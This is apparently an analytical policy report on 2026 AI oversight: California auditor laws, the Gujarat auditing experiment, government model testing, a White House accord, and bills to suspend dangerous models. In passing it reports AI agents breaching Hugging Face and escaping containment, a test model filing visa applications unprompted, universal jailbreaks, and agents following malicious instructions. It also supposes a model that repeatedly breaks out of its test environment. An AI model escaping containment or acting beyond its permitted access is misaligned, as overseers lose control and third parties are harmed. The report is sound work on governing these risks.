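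California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish the criteria and application rules by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the tests they propose. The law sets no common test, so two verifiers could examine the same model quite differently.

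**What they check.** The law concerns the risks of AI systems or models, and its minimum criteria for verifiers refer to a system or model "in operation". It is unclear whether that includes a research model a company is still testing, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult consumer, labour and civil-society organisations, but the law does not guarantee them a place.

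The agency can suspend or end a designation. It must write procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity and failure to follow appropriate standards.

Developers can refuse to hire a verifier without penalty. A verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require that report to include the verifier's findings about any company.

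The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors more closely. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out audits needed to comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor lists its services, credentials and methods and pays a fee. The state does not test its competence first, and registration is not an endorsement. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

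Registered auditors must refuse work if a financial or personal interest would compromise their independence, and they cannot evaluate systems they helped to build. Anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months cannot join the audit. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after approving its controls.

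The audit report must list the faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any gaps in the information or access that the auditor received. Describing those gaps could expose ignorance like the FAA's about MCAS, but the auditor gives the report to the developer and has no general duty to send it to the state. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board.

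MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards requirements for AI audits. Illinois has already taken the next step with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Mandatory audits cover developers who would rather not know about their faults, but they also make the choice of auditor more important, because those developers will now be buying audits too.

### When the audited company pays

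An auditor risks losing the client if it reports a serious fault, and losing its reputation and licence if it hides one. Which risk is larger depends on how easily the client can leave and how likely the state is to discover the deception.

Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and it finds a serious weakness in the developer's security. If it reports the weakness, there is a 60% chance that the developer will switch to another auditor, so reporting it has an expected cost of $3 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the state will find out and end its designation, which is worth $20 million in future profit, so the expected cost is $1 million.

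| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting the fault | Expected cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, 5% chance of exposure | $3 million | $1 million |
| Developer chooses, 20% chance of exposure | $3 million | $4 million |
| State assigns the auditor, 5% chance of exposure | Nothing | $1 million |

An auditor interested only in money is dishonest in the first case and honest in the other two. The state could also leave the chance of exposure at 5%, but it would then have to raise the penalty above $60 million, which might be more than the auditor is worth. Real auditors also care about their reputations and their consciences. But they can be too lenient without lying, by testing less or giving the client the benefit of every doubt.

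SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a favourable report, but it could still decline to renew the verifier's contract after an unfavourable one. AB 1405 likewise accepts that reasonable pay from the audited company does not, by itself, make an auditor biased. The evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill and the auditors in the White House accord would also risk losing future work over unfavourable reports wherever developers can choose and pay them.

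### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the old one.

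The new system had four main changes:

- The experiment assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

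Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many auditors worked under both systems and tended to report more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate reports.

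Because the plants were chosen at random, this is unusually strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence about any one feature, because the plants received all the changes together. For example, randomly assigning auditors without repeat measurements might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy.

California's laws adopt very little of the package:

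| Gujarat | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developer can choose | Developer can choose |
| Payment from a common pool | Developer may pay | Developer may pay |
| Fixed fee | Fee cannot depend on the result | No fixed fee |
| Repeat measurements | None required | None required, but auditors must keep records for 10 years |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | None |
| Results go to the regulator | Not required | Report goes to the developer |

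Copying the experiment for AI would take more than changing who pays the auditors. Two measurements of the soot from a chimney should give similar readings, but two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is safe. Accuracy bonuses would therefore suit narrower questions, such as whether a known attack gets past a developer's defences. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. With only two or three, a developer would soon know all of them and might offer jobs to their staff. Developers would also object to showing valuable secrets to an auditor they had not chosen.

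Repeat audits would be easier to introduce than payment from a common pool. AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt further standards of independence and competence, which might include a duty to cooperate when a second auditor rechecks a sample of the work. Paying auditors from a common pool would probably need a new law, because both acts expressly allow the audited company to pay them.

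## Voluntary government testing and the White House accord of 2026

California's verifiers will be private auditors who may depend on developers' fees. Britain and the United States also have government testers, who are paid by taxpayers and so do not risk losing clients. They examine frontier models before release, but only if the developer gives them access.

### What the government testers can see

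The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet done so. Access later improved, and the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These agreements are memoranda that create no legal duty.

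CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

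The American agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can use these versions to check whether a model that refuses to write an attack program is unable to write one or has only learned to refuse. Someone who steals the model or finds a way around its refusals can use any ability those refusals had blocked.

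The testers have found faults. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of that computer, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But finding them was getting harder. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

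CAISI used to publish some of its results. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test the model, since anyone can download it. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

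Neither institute can require a developer to submit a model, delay its release or fix a fault. CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure because Congress has never given it permanent legal standing. One director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

### The order of 2 June, step by step

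In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Officials began to discuss reviewing such models before release, and some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. An early draft of an executive order would have made the review mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model. President Trump declined to sign that draft in May.

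He signed a shorter version on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, with other officials, develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. They also set a threshold.
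2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. **Access.** The developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
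5. **No licence.** Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

The partners' turn comes after the government's 30 days, so the public may wait longer than that. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the government took all 30 days and the partners got another two weeks, the public launch would be in mid-April. Under the 90-day draft, it would have been in mid-June, by which time a competitor might have released a better model.

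Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models to pass it, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The NSA may have a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and may want to use the tools it is assessing for danger.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen could fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, but under its own agreements, so there are two overlapping government reviews, one of which has no legal basis.

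### A framework that nobody outside can read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether participating companies could also share models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question affects AISI, which depends on the same American companies for access.

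Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, access to the model is restricted, with secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

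The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a strange gap, since a company that discovers a danger can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies outside the meetings will not volunteer for a review they know little about. In Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary. Security may justify hiding the benchmark, but it does not obviously justify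 hiding the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or a company's right to challenge a decision.

### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

The government had already intervened in several releases before the framework existed:

- **Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.** On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to these Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, probably because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. They returned after the company had worked with officials on their security.
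- **GPT-5.6.** On 26 June OpenAI launched this model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of to the public. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and it took place the next day.
- **Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.** Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to this model before release.

Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell which later models have gone through it and what changed as a result.

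The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary in name only. Legally, this is an overstatement, because OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the order. But the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the same treatment. Officials have a sanction under export law, so the common complaint that the framework has none is only half right. No published rule tells companies when officials will use it.

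An informal government request is in some ways worse for a developer than a licence. An applicant for a reactor licence knows the requirements, can take part in a hearing and can go to court if the regulator refuses, whereas a developer facing an informal request may not know which test its model has failed. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

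Favouritism is a serious risk in the choice of partners. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can find and fix its weaknesses before criminals have anything similar, while its competitors wait. The order contains no criteria for choosing who gets this advantage, as a legal analysis on Mondaq points out. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use the provision against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in such a conflict because it had refused to loosen its terms for the Pentagon.

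The evidence of favouritism is weak. Anthropic's models did have unusual hacking ability, and the government also held back OpenAI's models, though more gently. But if officials had treated one company unfairly, the secrecy would make it very difficult to prove.

Supporters emphasise speed and trust. The administration designed its framework in two months, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). A company may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish it. The nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO make a similar argument, that secrecy keeps plant staff frank. This argument is reasonable for CAISI's original agreements, but harder to make for a review in which the same government may impose export controls if it dislikes what it finds.

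Others think even this much review is too slow. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. That delay is small by itself, but the harm would grow if every new model had to wait a month.

The more basic weakness is that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which would leave out research models like the main one in the Hugging Face breach. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", so the administration could move its reviews earlier without a new order. Even then, officials who tested whether a model can hack would not learn whether the company's containment would hold during training.

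### The accord of 29 September

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump and the leaders of six companies addressed what happens inside AI developers. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The text fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to set up:

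| Layer | What the company promises | What it can still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways | How strict the controls are |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Whether these staff can halt a training run |
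| External auditor or evaluator | To get an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Who does the assessment, what they see and whether the public can read it |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any faults | Which directors sit on it, and how quickly they must act |

The first layer improves on the June framework because it covers training. A company that kept this promise would have to prevent a breach like the one in July, even if it never planned to release the model.

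The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs an alarm to go off only after an agent has spent an hour on the open internet, the audit can be favourable as long as the alarm does that. Boeing's 737 MAX likewise complied with rules that turned out to be inadequate.

The fourth layer depends on who owns the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee his decisions.

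The accord contains no penalties. It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agree to meet regularly and establish standards. Two signatories could use different tests and both report success. On legislation, the accord says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

In 2023 President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to have outsiders test models before release. The accord extends this approach to training and to boards of directors, but it has the same weakness because a company can decide how much a promise requires. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms less warmly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police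 yourselves."

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now officially calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

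Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This small role is the only formal one for non-business stakeholders in the federal arrangements of 2026. The announcement gave them no seat or vote, and officials can ignore their advice. Cambridge, by contrast, turned most of its review board's advice into law.

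The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, in which it is supposed to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include containment during training, which the June framework largely did not cover.

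The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The system would be useful even without penalties. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. But the system would still rely on companies to report their own failures, and they have the most reason to delay when a failure is embarrassing.

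### Embedded evaluators and the antitrust problem

Companies could reduce this dependence on self-reporting by letting outsiders monitor them. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed putting third-party evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its competitors did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

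An embedded evaluator can see things that a tester who receives a finished model cannot. An outsider at OpenAI could have questioned the staff's decision to continue after the June alert, and one with the authority to stop the run might have prevented the breach. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants for much the same reason, but they have a legal right to be there, while a company can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator.

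Coordinating the pace of AI development is legally riskier. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly decided to wait six months before training larger models, a customer could argue that they had agreed to hold back a better product. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The law firm thinks the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns.

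A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Trump's signature would not necessarily help either. In 1940 the court upheld oil companies' convictions for price fixing even though they said federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. Agreements on common safety tests carry much less legal risk, because courts weigh their benefits against any harm to competition.

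This is why AI companies have asked for antitrust relief. Congress has granted limited relief before. A 1984 law, which covered Sematech, required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and reduced the damages participants could owe from three times the harm to the actual harm. A similar law could protect joint work on containment. Protecting a joint slowdown would be more dangerous, because companies could use the same meetings to delay products, divide up customers or keep prices high. The antitrust problem is therefore also an argument for regulation, since companies obeying an agency's rule on pace would not need to agree among themselves.

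### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often applied this ban to companies that misrepresented their own safeguards. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

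To win a deception case over the accord, the FTC would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. The strongest case would be against a developer that told customers an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one. A developer with a lenient auditor would be much harder to pursue, because the accord does not define "independent" or "robust". A company that publicly abandoned the accord would probably be safe, since it would no longer be misleading anyone.

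Even a successful first case of deception usually ends in an order to change the company's behavior, often for 20 years, and the company pays penalties only if it violates that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main method of getting money back for consumers through the courts.

For an incident like the Hugging Face breach, the FTC's power over *unfair* practices may be more useful. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC has used this power against companies with careless data security. It would not need to show a broken promise, although a court might treat the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

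It is unclear whether the FTC would act. Crowell & Moring list it among the bodies that are increasingly investigating AI developers. But its chairman also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, whose stated mission is to keep America ahead in AI and which answers to the President who signed the accord. State attorneys general, who do not work for the White House, can bring cases under their own consumer-protection laws.

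## Bills that would let the US government stop a model

The companies that signed the White House accord can still train, use and release a model over the government's objections, unless officials find some other law to use against them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department found one, and used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Three proposals would put the power to stop a model into a law written for AI:

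- Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would let a federal judge suspend a model if the Commerce Department asked.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by order, with the courts coming in later.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development straight away and create an agency to set the terms for resuming it.

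On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in a policy position, not a bill. Its earlier blueprint for a federal framework gives some idea of what it wants. The main requirements are evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably ties government purchases to safety conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint presents its duties as a list, although some must come before others.

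### California's threshold

AEGIS and FRONTIER both use figures from SB 53, a California law from September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

California's SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks a company has to plan for and report. A large developer must publish how it assesses such risks, and the state can fine a company that doesn't, but the law gives officials no power to stop a model. The federal proposals use the same figures to determine when the government may step in. A high threshold does little harm in a disclosure law, since companies can always disclose more, but under the federal proposals it would mean that officials could not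 stop a model over smaller risks.

The threshold applies to the harm a model might do, so officials would not have to wait for 50 deaths. An incident that hurt nobody could still be evidence of a much larger danger.

AEGIS covers fewer kinds of danger than FRONTIER. It covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A model that was very good at helping people make nerve gas would therefore fall under FRONTIER but probably not under AEGIS.

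### How the proposals differ

| | AEGIS | FRONTIER | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Present or impending" risk on the same scale, from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or superintelligence of any size |
| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Congress imposes the pause, and a new agency writes the rules for ending it |
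| What the government must show | Enough to persuade the judge that the risk meets the trigger | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with its factual basis | For the pause, only the amount of computing |
| Time | Evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Until the agency has rules and reviews in place; the ban is permanent |
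| Penalty for defiance | Contempt of court, at least | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful | "Corporate death penalty" for companies, up to 20 years in prison for people |
| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides new duties on the same subjects, with exceptions | The sponsors' summary mentions no override |

### An emergency order under FRONTIER

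The text that Obernolte introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail:

1. **Referral.** The biggest developers must hire an outside evaluator that the Commerce Department has licensed. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who can also act without a referral.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and orders the company to suspend or restrict the model. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
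3. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. **Final order.** The Secretary publishes a written finding. The order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. **Court.** The company can now sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order normally remains in force while the case goes on.

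An order can cover training and internal use as well as release. It also normally applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This makes "imminent" a weaker requirement than it looks, because a risk can be present even if the catastrophe is years away. A government lawyer could argue that a model with a small chance of causing a disaster in the next decade already qualifies. The company's lawyers would disagree, and Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying whether the catastrophe itself must be near.

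How much the fine would hurt depends on the company's revenue. FRONTIER's top tier starts at $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $10 million a day would be more than twice the revenue of a company at the bottom of that tier. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might be able to afford the fine, but its executives would probably worry more about prison. A separate House bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That bill would also let regulators throttle a model's abilities instead of shutting it down.

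Outside emergencies, the licensed evaluator would report to the company and the government simultaneously, at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a strange test for catastrophes, because a company could justify a larger chance of a pandemic by persuading its evaluator that the model would probably cure several cancers, and the people exposed to the pandemic would have no say in the decision.

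### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been quietly showing its draft bill to members of Congress. The draft would require developers to test frontier models, publish the results and accept regular visits from independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers would have to protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

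If an evaluator found an imminent risk, the Commerce Department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. Neither Commerce nor any other department, agency or officer could itself suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but also "weaker" than FRONTIER. AEGIS is weaker in that it covers fewer dangers and requires the government to win in court before a company must stop. Restricting the power to Commerce is also risky. If an administration was friendly with a company or didn't want to slow American AI down, the Commerce Secretary could choose not to act, and no other agency could step in. FRONTIER has much the same weakness.

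Another complaint is that Anthropic would be subject to a law it drafted. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* makes this point and adds that 50 people and $1 billion are high thresholds. Anthropic defended the draft in a statement to Bloomberg, carried in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, saying it lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". This is a real power that the government doesn't clearly have today. However, the statement refers only to deployments, and the press accounts refer to a model's release or use, so it is less clear that a judge could stop a training run.

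Anthropic also says that AEGIS represents the Advanced AI Framework it published in June, but the two seem to differ on who can stop a model. According to Parameter's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Threatens Global Security Like Nuclear Arms*, the framework would let federal agencies halt or withdraw any system that failed set safety benchmarks. Under AEGIS, an agency would have to ask a judge, and the danger would have to be imminent. Anthropic may now favor involving a judge because the Commerce Department shut down its best models for almost three weeks between the framework and AEGIS, though the framework may also just not have specified the procedure.

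### A pause at 10^25 operations

The Sanders–Casar bill would impose its pause without requiring any evidence of danger. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

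Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the proposed limit. If the bill had been law then, OpenAI could not have finished the model, and a company today could not use even half as much compute. FRONTIER's threshold of 10^26 operations is about five times GPT-4's training compute.

A low threshold has the advantage of taking longer to go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need only 10^25 in a little over three years. FRONTIER adapts poorly to this because its regulator may raise the threshold but not lower it. US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also starts at 10^26 but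 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition by rule. Lieu's bill instead covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Since $100 million buys more operations every year, the number of operations needed to reach that threshold would rise automatically.

A different problem with the permanent ban is that it defines superintelligence broadly. Most writers use the term for a system far beyond the best human minds, but the bill's definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Read literally, the ban may have covered Astra. Courts can strike down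 a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would surely ask them to.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving the company. In the announcement, Sanders's office argues that the bill would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their earlier promises to stop if the technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The last claim is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training in August, though it decided for itself when to resume.

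A pause in one country might only help developers elsewhere. To address this, the sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the pause would start before any such agreement existed.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only in-house. On 1 March an outside evaluator finishes an assessment and finds that Heron keeps breaking out of its test environment and can disable the control systems of a regional power grid. The evaluator thinks an escape in the next few weeks could kill more than 50 people.

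Under **AEGIS**, the evaluator has until 4 March to notify the Commerce Department, which then has to prepare a case for a judge. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary order within about a day, but the company may keep using Heron until then. If the judge thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, the company doesn't have to stop.

Under **FRONTIER**, the evaluator again has until 4 March. The Secretary issues a provisional order on 5 March without warning, and the company must stop at once. On 15 March, the last possible day, the company asks for a hearing, so the Secretary must decide by 14 April. The provisional order expires on 19 April at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it can run until 18 July, and the company can go to court for the first time.

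Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would have had to stop training Heron once training passed 10^25 operations, 5% of the way through, so no one would have learned whether the finished model was dangerous.

If Heron instead broke out once and copied some private code from another company, much as OpenAI's agents did in July, the damage would be far below $1 billion. AEGIS and FRONTIER would then allow a suspension only if officials could show that the next escape might be catastrophic. If Heron had needed only 8 × 10^25 operations, FRONTIER would not apply to it, however dangerous it was.

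### A judge or an expert agency

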